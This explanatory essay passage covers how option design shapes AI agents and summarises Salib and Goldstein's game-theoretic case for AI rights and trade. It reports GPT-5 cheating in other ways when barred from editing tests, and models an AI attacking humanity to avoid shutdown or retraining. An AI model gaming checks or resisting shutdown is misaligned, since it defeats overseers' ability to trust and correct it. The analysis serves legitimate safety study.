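Developers can give an uncertain agent the extra option of letting a person decide, which it prefers to acting alone. More often they remove options, and the agent then takes the next best one. When GPT-5 was instructed not to edit the tests, for example, it cheated in other ways. Bengio and colleagues compare the difficulty of specifying safe behavior to that of writing laws without loopholes, since people work hard to find loopholes when it is in their interest.

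Blocking an option can also make the agent harder to predict. Suppose a forecaster has listed options worth 10, 8 and 5 to the agent and doesn't know about two others worth 9 and 7. The forecaster correctly predicts that the agent will take the 10. If the developers block that option, the forecaster predicts the 8, but the agent takes the unlisted 9. If they block all the listed options, anything the agent does will be something the forecaster didn't foresee.

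Adding a harmless option worth 12 would prevent all of this, because the agent would prefer it to every other option, including those the forecaster missed. Nobody would have to find the missing options, though the developers would still need some reason to believe that none was worth more than 12. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for a person worked this way and greatly reduced its cheating on real software projects.

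Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this idea to conflict between humanity and AI systems with different goals. In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
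| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment would do little, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose.

They also consider giving AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. Suppose humans use the AI for their own purposes without destroying it, and the payoffs are 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans. The AI does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it 1,000, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it.

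This peace depends on the exact numbers. If attacking a side that doesn't fight back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from attacking. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would rather ignore the AI, and the arrangement would collapse. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans would keep honoring rights that require them to give something up.

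Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might sell a cancer treatment in return for computing power. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach, but courts can enforce many small deals. Trade makes both sides richer, so neither has to give up something for the other's benefit. If trade added 300 a year to each side's 3,000, each would have 5,100 after seven years, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

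This option would appeal to AI systems with many different goals, because money and computing power are useful for most goals. So the developers would need to know less about what a particular AI wants. But the AI would need to value future gains enough to wait for them, and the trade would have to continue for long enough.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI systems, for which all-out conflict would be risky. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from people. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could remain worthwhile even after AI systems become better than people at every task. Suppose an hour of an AI's time is worth $1,000, and it can do in six minutes a job that takes a person an hour. The job would take $100 worth of the AI's time, so the AI would gain by paying a person $20 to do it. The AI loses this reason to trade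 if it can cheaply run more copies of itself, because an hour of its time is then worth much less.

Trade would also give the AI property and computing power, and therefore more options. If these made it more likely to win a conflict, attacking would become more attractive, and the gains from trade would have to grow at least as fast to keep the peace.
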